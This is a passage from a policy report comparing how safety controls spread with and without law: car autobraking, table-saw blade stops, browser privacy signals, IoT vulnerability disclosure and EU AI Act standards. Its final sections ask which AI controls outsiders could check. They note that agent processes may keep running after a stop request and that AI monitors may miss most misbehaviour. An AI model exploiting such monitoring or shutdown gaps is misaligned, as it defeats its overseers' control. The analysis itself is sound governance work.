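| 2022 | 85% | 84% | 75% | 68% |
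| 2023 (to July) | 94% | 93% | 86% | 73% |

PARTS calls the pledge "instrumental" in the rise of automatic braking. Its own data make this hard to establish, because lane keeping assistance rose from 1% to 86% over the same years without a pledge. But the pledge may have helped other features spread, including lane keeping, because a camera installed for braking can also read lane markings.

Figures for individual companies are better evidence that the pledge mattered, because the slowest companies caught up quickly near the deadline, and customer demand rarely jumps like that just before a deadline. In the 2017 figures published by NHTSA, Audi had fitted the system to 73% of its vehicles, Ford to 2% and Porsche to none. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) reports that ten companies reached the target early, but five were still below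 half in 2020. IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) reports that Stellantis then went from 43% to over 95% in one year. In the final year, General Motors rose from 73% to 98% and Porsche from 70% to 96%.

Companies also met the pledge's targets but sometimes did little more. They had until 2026 to equip heavier pickups and vans, and could count them together with their lighter vehicles. In 2023 General Motors met the combined target while fitting automatic braking to only 6% of its heavier vehicles. All the companies have now met the last deadline, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), and Stellantis now fits automatic braking to all of its heavier vehicles, up from 47%.

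#### What the brakes achieved

Automatic braking works, at least for preventing crashes into the car in front. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched equipment records with police reports from 16 states. Cars with automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than cars without it, and had 55% fewer of these crashes with moderate or worse injuries. Newer generations of the technology did better than older ones, with a 53% reduction compared with 44%.

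Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists cut the relevant crashes by only 8.5%, even though 92% of model year 2023 vehicles had it. A count of installed systems would not have shown this difference. Both estimates are for cars built with the feature, because PARTS could not tell whether drivers had switched it off.

#### The stricter federal rule

In 2021 Congress ordered a binding minimum standard for crash avoidance, and NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. When a collision is imminent, the brakes must also engage at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year.

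Carmakers petitioned against the rule within weeks. NHTSA replied that November with *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2024), which clarified the requirements for warning signals and corrected an error in a pedestrian test but left the main requirements unchanged. The industry's trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025, and the court has put the case on hold while the government reviews the rule.

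The automatic emergency braking rule is still formally in force, with a deadline of September 2029 for large manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed extending the deadline to September 2031, and it is taking public comments. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that in preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

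The Alliance calls the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology. It also warns that cars would brake unpredictably and that manufacturers might stop selling some models, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French version of a Reuters report. False alarms are a fair concern, since braking hard for a shadow can cause the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent. NHTSA also worries that manufacturers, which certify their own cars, could not legally sell models they could not certify as compliant, according to the notice quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*.

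Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension an "unnecessary delay". In a statement quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), the group found it odd that the same department was hurrying to approve driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking. The argument has some force, but a driverless car can carry more expensive sensors than a family car.

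#### Did the pledge work because regulators stood behind it?

NHTSA helped by bringing the companies together, lending the pledge its authority and publishing progress reports. Everyone involved also knew that it had the power to write a rule. The agency later said that the results it published in 2019 confirmed its prediction that a voluntary approach would lead to faster deployment.

But the threat of a rule was weak for most of the period. In January 2016 consumer groups petitioned NHTSA to make automatic braking compulsory, and a year later it refused. As in Fleckinger and Glachant's model, voluntary action seems to have made the regulator less willing to impose a rule. Congress did not order a rule until November 2021, by which time four in five new cars already had the system. The last companies to comply did so after that law passed, but their pledge was also coming due, so the effects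 of the two pressures can't be separated.

Carmakers faced other pressures throughout. IIHS made automatic braking part of its safety ratings and later added pedestrian and night-time tests. Carmakers also covet the government's five-star ratings, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request*. Drivers who pay for automatic braking benefit from it themselves.

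The pledge therefore had no backstop in the strict sense, because nobody had announced what would happen if it failed. A regulator's involvement, a public count and a product that buyers wanted were probably enough to spread a modest version of the technology, but they did not produce cars that could pass the FMVSS 127 tests. Critics of the pledge have a point that only a government rule can guarantee performance, although FMVSS 127 has not yet done so.

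### Table saws

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a way to stop the blade when it touches skin. The saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade. A human body conducts electricity far better than dry wood, so touching the blade changes the signal, which releases a spring that drives an aluminium block into the teeth. The blade stops within a few thousandths of a second and drops below the table. The user gets a nick and has to replace the blade and the brake cartridge.

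Gass tried to license the invention to the large toolmakers. When they didn't agree on terms, he and his partners founded SawStop, which began selling saws in 2004.

UL, an American safety-testing organisation, publishes the industry's voluntary standard, UL 987, and committees that include manufacturers vote on its content. Revisions in the 2000s added a better blade guard and a riving knife, a plate behind the blade that stops wood from pinching it and flying back at the user. The standard did not require the blade to stop on contact with skin, and a later proposal to require this failed to win consensus. A guard protects users only if they leave it on, and some common cuts require removing it.

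#### Twenty-two years of proposals

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimated in its 2017 proposal that table saws sent 33,400 people to emergency departments in 2015. About 30,800 of them had touched the blade, and 4,700 had an amputation.

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, as Congress amended it in 1981, the CPSC must rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own rule if following the standard would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk and manufacturers are likely to comply substantially. To issue a rule, the agency must find that the standard fails at least one of these tests, that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk.

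The law keeps the government from duplicating standards that already work. It also gives an industry a reason to adopt and follow a moderate standard, since wide compliance removes one of the two grounds for intervention. With table saws, the main dispute was whether better guards were adequate.

Gass and others petitioned the CPSC for a rule in 2003. The commissioners voted to grant the petition in July 2006, then lost their quorum within days. The agency issued an advance notice in 2011, a full proposal in 2017 and a revised one in 2023. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

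The table-saw requirement was clear and left the method to the manufacturer. When a probe standing in for a finger approached the spinning blade at one metre per second, the saw had to limit the cut to 3.5 millimetres. The probe covers that distance in 3.5 thousandths of a second, so only an automatic control could pass.

#### Patents and price

In practice, toolmakers had few methods to choose from because SawStop held many patents. In 2016 Bosch began selling a saw that pulled the blade below the table without damaging it. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which found infringement and barred imports of the saw in 2017. Toolmakers could then argue, with some justification, that a performance rule would give SawStop a monopoly. In 2024 SawStop promised to let anyone use a key patent if the rule took effect.

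Cost was the other obstacle. The CPSC expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more. It still estimated the net benefit to society at $625 million to $2.3 billion a year, mainly because hand injuries are so expensive.

Market demand for this technology can be weak even though most of that benefit goes to the person using the saw. A hobbyist choosing between two saws may not expect to be careless, and the buyer is often not the user, as in a school or a building firm. The manufacturer gains little from adding the technology unless customers sue. In 2010 a Boston jury awarded $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, whose hand was badly injured by a Ryobi saw, after he argued that the saw should have had this kind of technology. That single verdict did not persuade the industry to change its cheapest models.

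Adoption therefore stayed largely confined to SawStop's own products, while compliance with UL 987 was widespread. The CPSC found no discernible change in blade-contact injuries between 2004 and 2015. This is only weak evidence that the better guards achieved little, because people keep saws for many years and most of those in use in 2015 probably predated the new guards. It also doesn't show how many injuries a mandate would have prevented, since some hobbyists would have kept an old saw rather than pay twice as much for a new one.

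### The three industries compared

The table separates the carmakers' pledge from the federal rule because the two required very different performance.

| Control | Who benefits most | Can an outsider test it? | How credible was the legal pressure? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading checks and kill functions | The firm, then other traders | Yes, by simulating a faulty program | A law in force, though Knight's fine was tiny beside its loss | Near-universal duty, uneven quality |
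| Automatic braking under the pledge | The buyer and the car in front | Yes, on a track | Weak until 2021 | 4% to 94% of new cars in eight years |
| Automatic braking under FMVSS 127 | The same people, plus pedestrians | Yes, on a track | A fixed date that the regulator now proposes to move | Current cars struggle with the tests |
| Blade-stopping saws | The user, who may not be the buyer | Yes, with a probe | Weak, with proposals but no final rule | Mostly one company's saws |

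The blade stop had the clearest test of the four controls but spread the least, so making a control easy to specify and check is not enough to get it adopted. Price explains much of the difference. NHTSA put the cost of FMVSS 127, the automatic braking rule, at $354 million a year, or about $23 for each of roughly 15.5 million new vehicles. The blade stop would have doubled the price of a cheap saw. A stop control for an AI agent should add little cost per customer for a large developer, as automatic braking does per vehicle. For a small company with a single agent and few customers, the added cost could be proportionally closer to that of the blade stop.

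## Browser privacy signals and connected devices before and after legal backing

Price matters much less when the control is a line of text sent by a browser or a page on a company's website. The specification for each was much the same before and after a law required companies to follow it, so these two cases show more directly what the law added.

### Do Not Track

A browser loads a web page by sending the site a short request. In 2011 Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari gained a setting that added a line to this request, "DNT: 1", meaning that the user did not want to be tracked. Chrome followed in 2012. The line did not block tracking, so a site could read it and track the user anyway.

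The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, set up a working group in September 2011. Specifying how to send the signal was easy, but the group also had to define how a site should respond, which W3C tried to settle in a separate document. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, proposed limiting how long companies could link a user to the specific pages visited, while still letting them use presumed interests such as "interested in travel". The group rejected this in July 2013, after nearly two years of talks and eight face-to-face meetings, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2013). The alliance then left, saying in a letter published by AdExchanger that the group could not produce a workable solution.

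Sites could lose advertising income by honouring Do Not Track and lost nothing by ignoring it. In 2012 Microsoft turned the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10, which gave advertisers the excuse that it no longer expressed the user's choice. A California law of 2013 required sites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but a site could comply by stating that it did not respond.

W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2016) records that the group closed on 17 January 2019. W3C closed it because too few companies had deployed the specification and there was no sign of further support.

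### Global Privacy Control

A group of publishers, browser makers and researchers launched Global Privacy Control in 2020. It works in nearly the same way, with the browser adding the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to its requests, but the signal has a narrower meaning. W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025), a working draft, describes a signal that conveys a person's request to websites, and the W3C editors' text defines it as a request that sites "do not sell or share" the person's data.

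California law already gave residents the right to make that request. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) enforces the law alongside the state's attorney general. Under the rules in the agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), a business that sells or shares personal information must treat the signal as a valid opt-out for the browser or device and for any profile linked to it. If the business knows who the person is, the opt-out covers that person too. At least five US states now require businesses to honour the signal, according to W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026).

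The first penalty came in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million, according to the law firm Lowenstein (2026). Most of the other penalties are recent.

| Company | Date | Penalty | What regulators alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million | It did not process the signal |
| Healthline | July 2025 | $1.55 million | Its opt-outs did not work properly |
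| Tractor Supply | 2025 | $1.35 million | Mostly poor disclosure; the order also requires it to recognise signals |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | It applied the signal to one device and not the whole account |
| PlayOn Sports | March 2026 | $1.1 million | It did not recognise signals or offer its own opt-out |
| FedEx | November 2026 | $2.975 million | Its websites ignored the signal |
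| Hertz | November 2026 | $1.55 million | It ignored the signal for part of the period |
| Filson | November 2026 | $217,987, cut because it could not pay more | It ignored the signal, and its other opt-out methods failed |
| Polaris | November 2026 | $910,986, plus $150,000 to Minnesota | Some of its trackers did not process the signal |

The November figures come from Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Takeaways From CalPrivacy’s Four November Opt-Out Actions (And Minnesota’s First)* (2026). The Healthline and Disney figures come from Duball's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*, and the Tractor Supply figure comes from National Law Review's *Escalated CCPA Enforcement Delivers Record $2.75M Settlement and Expanded Focus* (2026). Mondaq reports the PlayOn case.

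Several of these companies had an opt-out control that only partly worked, so checking only whether each site had one would have missed the faults. Disney's control did not cover every device on an account, so a viewer who sent the signal from a laptop could still have data sold through a television. On Hertz's Dollar and Thrifty sites, advertising cookies appeared to be off already, but closing the window with the "X" turned them back on. Polaris told Minnesota's attorney general that it had fixed its faults, but later tests found more, according to Benesch's *California Keeps Its Foot On The Gas* (2026).

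Regulators have responded by ordering tests. FedEx must test its opt-out settings at least quarterly for three years, on both the live site and the test version, according to Hunton's *CalPrivacy Fines FedEx $2.975 Million for CCPA Violations Involving Online Tracking*. Hertz has a similar duty and must also publish how many opt-outs it receives through signals, according to National Law Review's *CalPrivacy Enforcement News*.

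#### How many websites comply?

A site can declare that it honours the signal by publishing a small file, gpc.json, at a fixed address. *WG New Spec* reports that more than 385,000 sites did so in August 2026. But according to the trade publication PPC Land, the file shows only that a site is aware of the signal, not that it complies with it.

*Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) followed a set of websites for a year from November 2022. The number of sites with a gpc.json file rose from 18 to 56 by the time enforcement of California's amended privacy law began in July 2023, then levelled off. Far more sites mentioned the signal in their privacy policies, with 1,350 doing so by November 2023.

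The researchers also looked at the US Privacy string, a short code that tells advertising companies whether a user has opted out. Comparing the code with the browser's opt-out signal on and off is a good but imperfect automatic test of compliance. Some sites always reported an opt-out, whatever the browser sent, because they claimed never to sell data. There were 1,173 of these sites at the start of the study and 778 at the end. FedEx made a similar claim in its privacy policy, but CalPrivacy alleged that it was running third-party trackers for targeted advertising. A thorough test therefore has to examine both the code and the data that leaves the page.

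Amazon received about 349.5 million opt-out requests in 2025, most of them from visits with the signal already on. This figure counts requests, not people, and doesn't cover smaller sites, but Do Not Track never produced anything comparable.

Even so, the chance of a penalty is low. Regulators can use browser software to check how many sites at once handle the signal, yet FedEx paid only in 2026 for ignoring a duty that, according to Hunton, dated from 2020. In the adoption model, a simple test makes it easier to raise the probability of detection, but someone still has to run the test and bring the case. In September 2025, California, Colorado and Connecticut began a joint investigation of businesses that ignore the signal, as Goodwin's *Multistate Privacy Enforcement Sweep Puts Global Privacy Control In The Spotlight* (2025) describes. The run of cases since then suggests that penalties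 are becoming more likely.

#### The browsers that don't send it

The law required websites to honor the signal but didn't require browser makers to include it. Chrome and Safari don't send it, according to the web reference site http.dev. Firefox sends it by default only in private browsing, while Brave and DuckDuckGo always send it by default. Most people therefore had a legal right to opt out automatically but used a browser that couldn't send the request.

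In October 2025, California passed the Opt Me Out Act (AB 566). The act requires browsers to offer an opt-out signal from 1 January 2027, and California is the first state to require this, according to CalPrivacy's *Annual Report 2025*. Users will still have to turn the signal on if their browser leaves it off.

#### Is the comparison fair?

Legal backing only partly explains the difference in adoption between Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control, because the signals themselves also differ. Do Not Track never had an agreed meaning, whereas Global Privacy Control relies on "sell" and "share", which California's statute defines. Global Privacy Control is also narrower. A shop that honours it can still record what a customer does on its own website and recommend products accordingly, so compliance costs less than honouring a broad ban on tracking would have.

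All the major browsers offered Do Not Track by the end of 2012. Fewer send the newer signal, which further limits what businesses lose by complying with it. The newer signal also benefited from timing, since by 2020 privacy laws had already pushed advertising companies to build ways of passing on a user's choices. If the 2027 law leads many more Californians to opt out, businesses will have more to lose by complying, and regulators will learn whether fines of $1 million to $3 million are enough.

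The default setting probably matters less than advertisers claimed in 2012, because Brave and DuckDuckGo send the new signal by default and some large companies honour it. The law is still the most likely reason for most of the difference. The earlier signal had no agreed definition and no penalty for ignoring it, and it failed for eight years. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, had said that companies might change their minds if regulators enforced opt-out rights or if software that blocks trackers spread. A cleaner test would compare how the same websites treat the signal from visitors in California and from visitors in a state without such a law.

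### Connected devices

Security researchers often find flaws in products such as internet-connected cameras and door locks. A manufacturer can publish a vulnerability disclosure policy to explain how to report a flaw and what will happen next. Without one, researchers may end up reporting a serious flaw to customer service.

The British government published a voluntary code of practice for these devices in October 2018. The second of its 13 guidelines asked manufacturers for a disclosure policy. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications, built on the code in its 2020 standard, EN 303 645. Under the standard, manufacturers "shall" publish a policy with contact details and timelines for acknowledging a report and giving updates. But a manufacturer could ignore the whole standard. IoT Australia (2020) made the same point about Australia's draft code, which could only recommend a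 policy.

The UK then turned part of the code into law. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act passed in 2022, and its security rules took effect on 29 April 2024. They ban universal default passwords and require manufacturers to say how long a product will receive security updates and to publish a contact for reporting flaws, with timelines. Meeting the matching parts of EN 303 645 is one way to comply. Retailers also have duties under the Act. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

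#### Eight surveys of manufacturers

The security consultancy Copper Horse has surveyed manufacturers since August 2018, two months before the code, on behalf of the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body. Its researchers list popular devices at large retailers around the world and check each manufacturer's website for a disclosure policy. From 2020 they also recorded whether the policy gave timelines, which the UK law now requires.

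| Survey | Manufacturers | With a policy | With a policy and timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 331 | 32 (9.7%) | Not recorded |
| 2019 | 330 | 44 (13.3%) | Not recorded |
| 2020 | 338 | 64 (18.9%) | 4 (1.2%) |
| 2021 | 315 | 68 (21.6%) | 21 (6.7%) |
| 2022 | 332 | 90 (27.1%) | 34 (10.2%) |
| 2023 | 446 | 107 (24.0%) | 42 (9.4%) |
| 2024 | 458 | 163 (35.6%) | 97 (21.2%) |
| 2025 | 491 | 199 (40.5%) | 136 (27.7%) |

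The first two rows draw on the IoT Security Foundation's *New IoTSF research identifies poor security practice of producers of connected products* and on *IoT Security Foundation survey highlights lack of vulnerability reporting* (2020). The next three are from *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and Rogers, 2023), which calculated that adoption rose by about 4.3 percentage points a year up to 2022.

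The share fell in 2023 because Panesar, Neve and Rogers (2023) added 121 manufacturers, many of them obscure, and only six of these had a policy. Among the companies carried over from 2022, the share rose to 31.1%. The list also changes every year as companies close or stop selling connected devices, and in 2025 the researchers changed how they sampled Amazon and AliExpress.

#### How much did the law change?

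Adoption rose by 11.6 percentage points in 2024, the year the law took effect, and by 4.9 points in 2025, close to the earlier pace of 4.3 points a year. At that earlier pace, adoption in the larger sample would have reached about 32.6% in 2025. The actual figure was about eight points higher, a difference of nearly 40 manufacturers that accounts for roughly half of the increase since 2023.

The same numbers could also mean that the law changed little. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Neve and Rogers, 2024) notes that the 2024 result was close to a prediction made by extending the trend in the older, smaller sample. But the larger sample started seven points lower and had to improve unusually fast to catch up with that trend, so the estimate of half seems more reasonable. It is still rough, partly because the mix of manufacturers changes.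 In 2025, 24 existing manufacturers gained a policy and five lost one, while 16 of the 68 newcomers arrived with one.

The figures on timelines are stronger evidence. The number of manufacturers whose policies gave timelines rose by eight in 2023, by 55 in 2024 and by 39 in 2025. The number of policies without timelines went from 65 to 63 over the last two of those years, so all the net growth was in policies that met the legal requirement. Some manufacturers mention the Act by name. Casio had no contact for researchers in 2023 and then added a page titled "PSTI Report a Vulnerability", after the Act's initials.

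For a rough comparison between countries, the researchers checked the makers of popular products at a few retailers in each region and counted how many had a policy.

| Retailers in | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 23 of 41 (56%) | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
| EU | 38 of 67 (57%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| US | 22 of 58 (38%) | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

The UK improved most in the first year of the law, even without the three British retailers that the researchers added in 2024. Excluding them leaves the UK at 69%. By 2025 the US had gained more overall. This doesn't necessarily count against the law, because a policy that a manufacturer posts online for British customers also serves American ones. Manufacturers were also preparing for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will require disclosure policies from December 2027. The samples are small,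 and the same manufacturer can appear at several shops.

The survey is global, so the 59% of manufacturers without a policy in 2025 are not all breaking British law, as many may not sell in Britain. The Amazon UK results are more worrying because six of the 15 manufacturers the researchers checked there had no policy more than a year after the law took effect. At Currys, John Lewis and Argos, all the manufacturers checked had one.

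Most companies that sell connected devices to businesses had policies without being subject to this law. Copper Horse found them at 35 of 49 such companies in 2021 and at 44 of 48 in 2024. Business customers are more likely than consumers to ask about security, so the law can add more in the consumer market, where the third premise of the case for regulation is stronger.

#### Policies that don't work

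A published policy can be useless. Casio's new page passed the survey's test even though it linked to a form that nobody outside the company could open, because its permissions were set wrongly. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tefal's product manuals gave a web address for reporting flaws that no longer loaded. The exercise-bike maker Peloton met the recommended response times for only 11% of reports on HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for companies. That is a poor rate, though some of the reports may have been hard to resolve.

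Many of the newer policies are in the legal section of a website, where researchers are unlikely to look. Fewer than one in ten manufacturers use security.txt, the standard machine-readable file for contact details. Panesar and colleagues wonder whether some companies publish policies only to meet a requirement. A law can quickly increase the number of policies and still leave researchers without anyone to contact.

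### Which AI controls could outsiders check?

Both laws impose a short requirement that outsiders can check without the company's permission. A program can send the privacy signal and test how a website responds. It can also look for a security.txt file, but a person usually has to read the policy itself to see whether it gives timelines. By comparison, the New York hiring law failed partly because outsiders couldn't tell which employers it covered.

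| AI control | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Published incident contact | Whether a test report gets a reply, and how fast | Whether anyone fixes the problem |
| Identity that an agent shows to websites | Whether its requests carry a name that the site can verify | Agents that the company runs without one |
| Advertised stop interface | Whether a test agent stops sending requests | Processes still running elsewhere |
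| Log retention | Very little without access | Whether the logs are complete |
| Internal monitoring | Whether the company says it monitors | What the monitoring misses |

An incident contact is the closest match and would cost a developer almost nothing. It would have helped the hotel whose website was crashed by a travel agency's AI agent, but only if the hotel could tell whose agent it was. A law on incident contacts would therefore work better alongside one on agent identity.

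A stop interface needs more design. Each company that runs agents could publish a file at a fixed web address, like gpc.json, saying where to send a stop request and how quickly the agent will respond. If outsiders could shut down an agent completely, a competitor could sabotage the travel agency by halting its bookings every morning. Global Privacy Control suggests a solution, because its signal binds only the business that receives it. The hotel's request could likewise stop the agent from using the hotel's website without affecting its other work. Staff at the company running the agent would still be able to shut it down completely.

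The hotel can see only whether the requests stop, so this interface would supplement, not replace, the 300 trials in the specimen requirement. Regulators would also have to test it by sending stop requests, because if they only counted published files, they would reward the AI equivalent of Casio's form.

The quality of internal monitoring, by contrast, can't be checked from outside. Reviewers found the gaps in OpenAI's system because the company gave them access, and a scan of its website would not have revealed them. A law could require developers to publish the share of traffic they monitor, but a developer could cover 99.9% of it with a detector that catches very little. To test the detector, an inspector needs inside access to plant misbehaviour and see whether it triggers an alert.

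British legislators faced a similar choice with the 2018 code of practice. They made the disclosure policy compulsory, but instead of requiring companies to keep software updated, they required them only to say how long updates would last. The tenth guideline, which asks companies to monitor data from their devices for signs of security problems, is still voluntary.

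## The EU AI Act: legal duties that depend on unfinished standards

Unlike the British law on connected devices, the EU AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk AI systems, along with logging, human oversight and a way to stop them. But the Act states these duties in general terms and relies on harmonised standards for the detail. By late October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had finished only one of those standards, and legislators had already postponed the duties.

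### From a legal duty to a cited standard

The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985. For the AI Act, the process normally takes five steps:

1. The Act sets a requirement, such as the Article 14 rule on bringing a system to a halt in a safe state.
2. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request.
3. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes a draft, and national standards bodies invite public comments on it in a stage called the enquiry.
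4. The national bodies hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission assesses the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

A company that follows the standard gets the presumption of conformity in Article 40 only after the fifth step.

In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the European Commission lists the criteria it will use to assess standards. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product, not the maker's competence or resources. A rule that every process must end within 30 seconds would meet these criteria well. Human oversight requirements would have more difficulty meeting them, because an overseer's ability to notice errors depends partly on training and workload.

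#### If the standards bodies fail

Article 41 lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if CEN and CENELEC refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver inadequate standards, and if no suitable standard is expected within a reasonable time. Companies that follow these specifications get the same presumption of conformity. This fallback puts pressure on the standards bodies rather than on AI companies.

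The pressure has been weak. CEN and CENELEC had already missed two deadlines when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, but the Commission said it had no plans for common specifications and might issue guidance instead. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

In *CEN and CENELEC’s response to the Single Market Strategy* (2025), the standards bodies argue that the Commission should use this power only in exceptional cases. Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, agrees in *Common Specifications* and wants clearer safeguards for transparency and inclusiveness when officials do the drafting. These concerns are sensible because officials working quickly may lack a committee's engineering knowledge. But if the Commission never uses the power, the standards bodies have little to fear from missing a deadline.

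In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation law with binding deadlines and clearer rules on common specifications. It would also let the Commission send some requests to other standards organisations, according to Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026). Losing work to a competitor may be a more believable threat to CEN and CENELEC than common specifications, which the Commission is reluctant to write. Parliament and the Council still have to approve the proposal.

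### How the standards fell behind

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. An updated request in June 2025 extended the deadline to August, and they missed that too, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found substantial problems with their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and the way they fitted together. The Commission also ruled out the shortcut of using ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act's quality management duty in Article 17, because it found that the international standard had a different concept of risk and different objectives. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity.

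#### Skipping a vote

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up work on the standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft passed its enquiry, the national bodies would skip the formal vote. The boards aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

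Working groups would still see each draft, and the enquiry would stay open to everyone. But when the national bodies skip the vote, JTC 21 deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version. If a commenter noticed that a stop requirement covered an agent but not the processes it had launched, the first published version could still contain the mistake, and companies could rely on it until the revision unless the Commission caught it.

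*Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that several members of the committee objected, warning that the measures could undermine consensus and seriously harm standardisation. It says the affected drafts concern trustworthiness, datasets and bias, so they probably include those on logging and human oversight, which belong to the "AI trustworthiness framework" series. A draft still needs a positive enquiry, but the objection is serious because the national bodies lose their second look at the text, when they would normally check whether the committee had dealt with their comments.

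#### Where each standard stands

The table combines dates from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), DIN and Digital Policy Alert. The closing date for human oversight is the German one.

| Standard | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Adopted 12 July 2026; in force as a harmonised standard from 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry closed 30 July 2026 |
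| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry closed 30 July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry closed 20 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight, including stopping | Enquiry closed 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Bias; data quality | Enquiries planned for September 2026 |

On 21 October 2026 the European Parliament's researchers reported that all the harmonised standards except EN 18286 were still under development. The logging and oversight drafts need publication and the Commission's assessment, so neither is likely to reach the Official Journal before 2027. The bias and data drafts will probably miss the end-of-2026 target too, since their enquiries were not due to start until September.

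The first standard, EN 18286, gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 only, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. A provider could follow it fully and still have to prove by other means that its system keeps adequate logs and halts in a safe state. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that the standard "changes everything", and it does give companies a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. National bodies also approved it in a formal vote, so it did not rely on the shortcut.

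### Postponing the duties

The Act divides high-risk systems into two groups. The first covers listed uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and the second covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Duties for the first group were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, and duties for the second a year later.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that included a delay. Parliament and the Council reached agreement on 7 May 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the first group's duties would have started.

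| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation cites late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. Finishing the standards on time would therefore not have solved the whole problem.

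Two other changes affect shutdown and monitoring. AI in machinery, such as factory robots, moves out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into the EU's machinery law. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, companies can use the AI Act's standards to show they comply. The Commission also loses its power to impose a template for post-market monitoring plans. It must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This gives providers more freedom but will make their plans harder to compare.

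#### A start date tied to the standards

The Commission originally proposed that the start of the duties would depend on its decision that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, as quoted in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025). According to Digital Policy Alert, the duties would have applied to the first group of systems six months after that decision and to the second group after 12 months. They would have started by the dates in the table above even without a decision.

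Parliament and the Council kept those final dates but dropped the condition. Under the proposal, a decision on 1 February 2027 would have started the duties for hiring systems on 1 August 2027. The adopted law starts them on 2 December 2027, regardless of when the standards are ready.

The two approaches give companies different reasons to finish the standards. Many of the experts on JTC 21 work for companies that will have to comply. Under the proposal, each month they delayed the standards could have postponed the duties by a month, up to the final date, and saved their employers a month of compliance costs.

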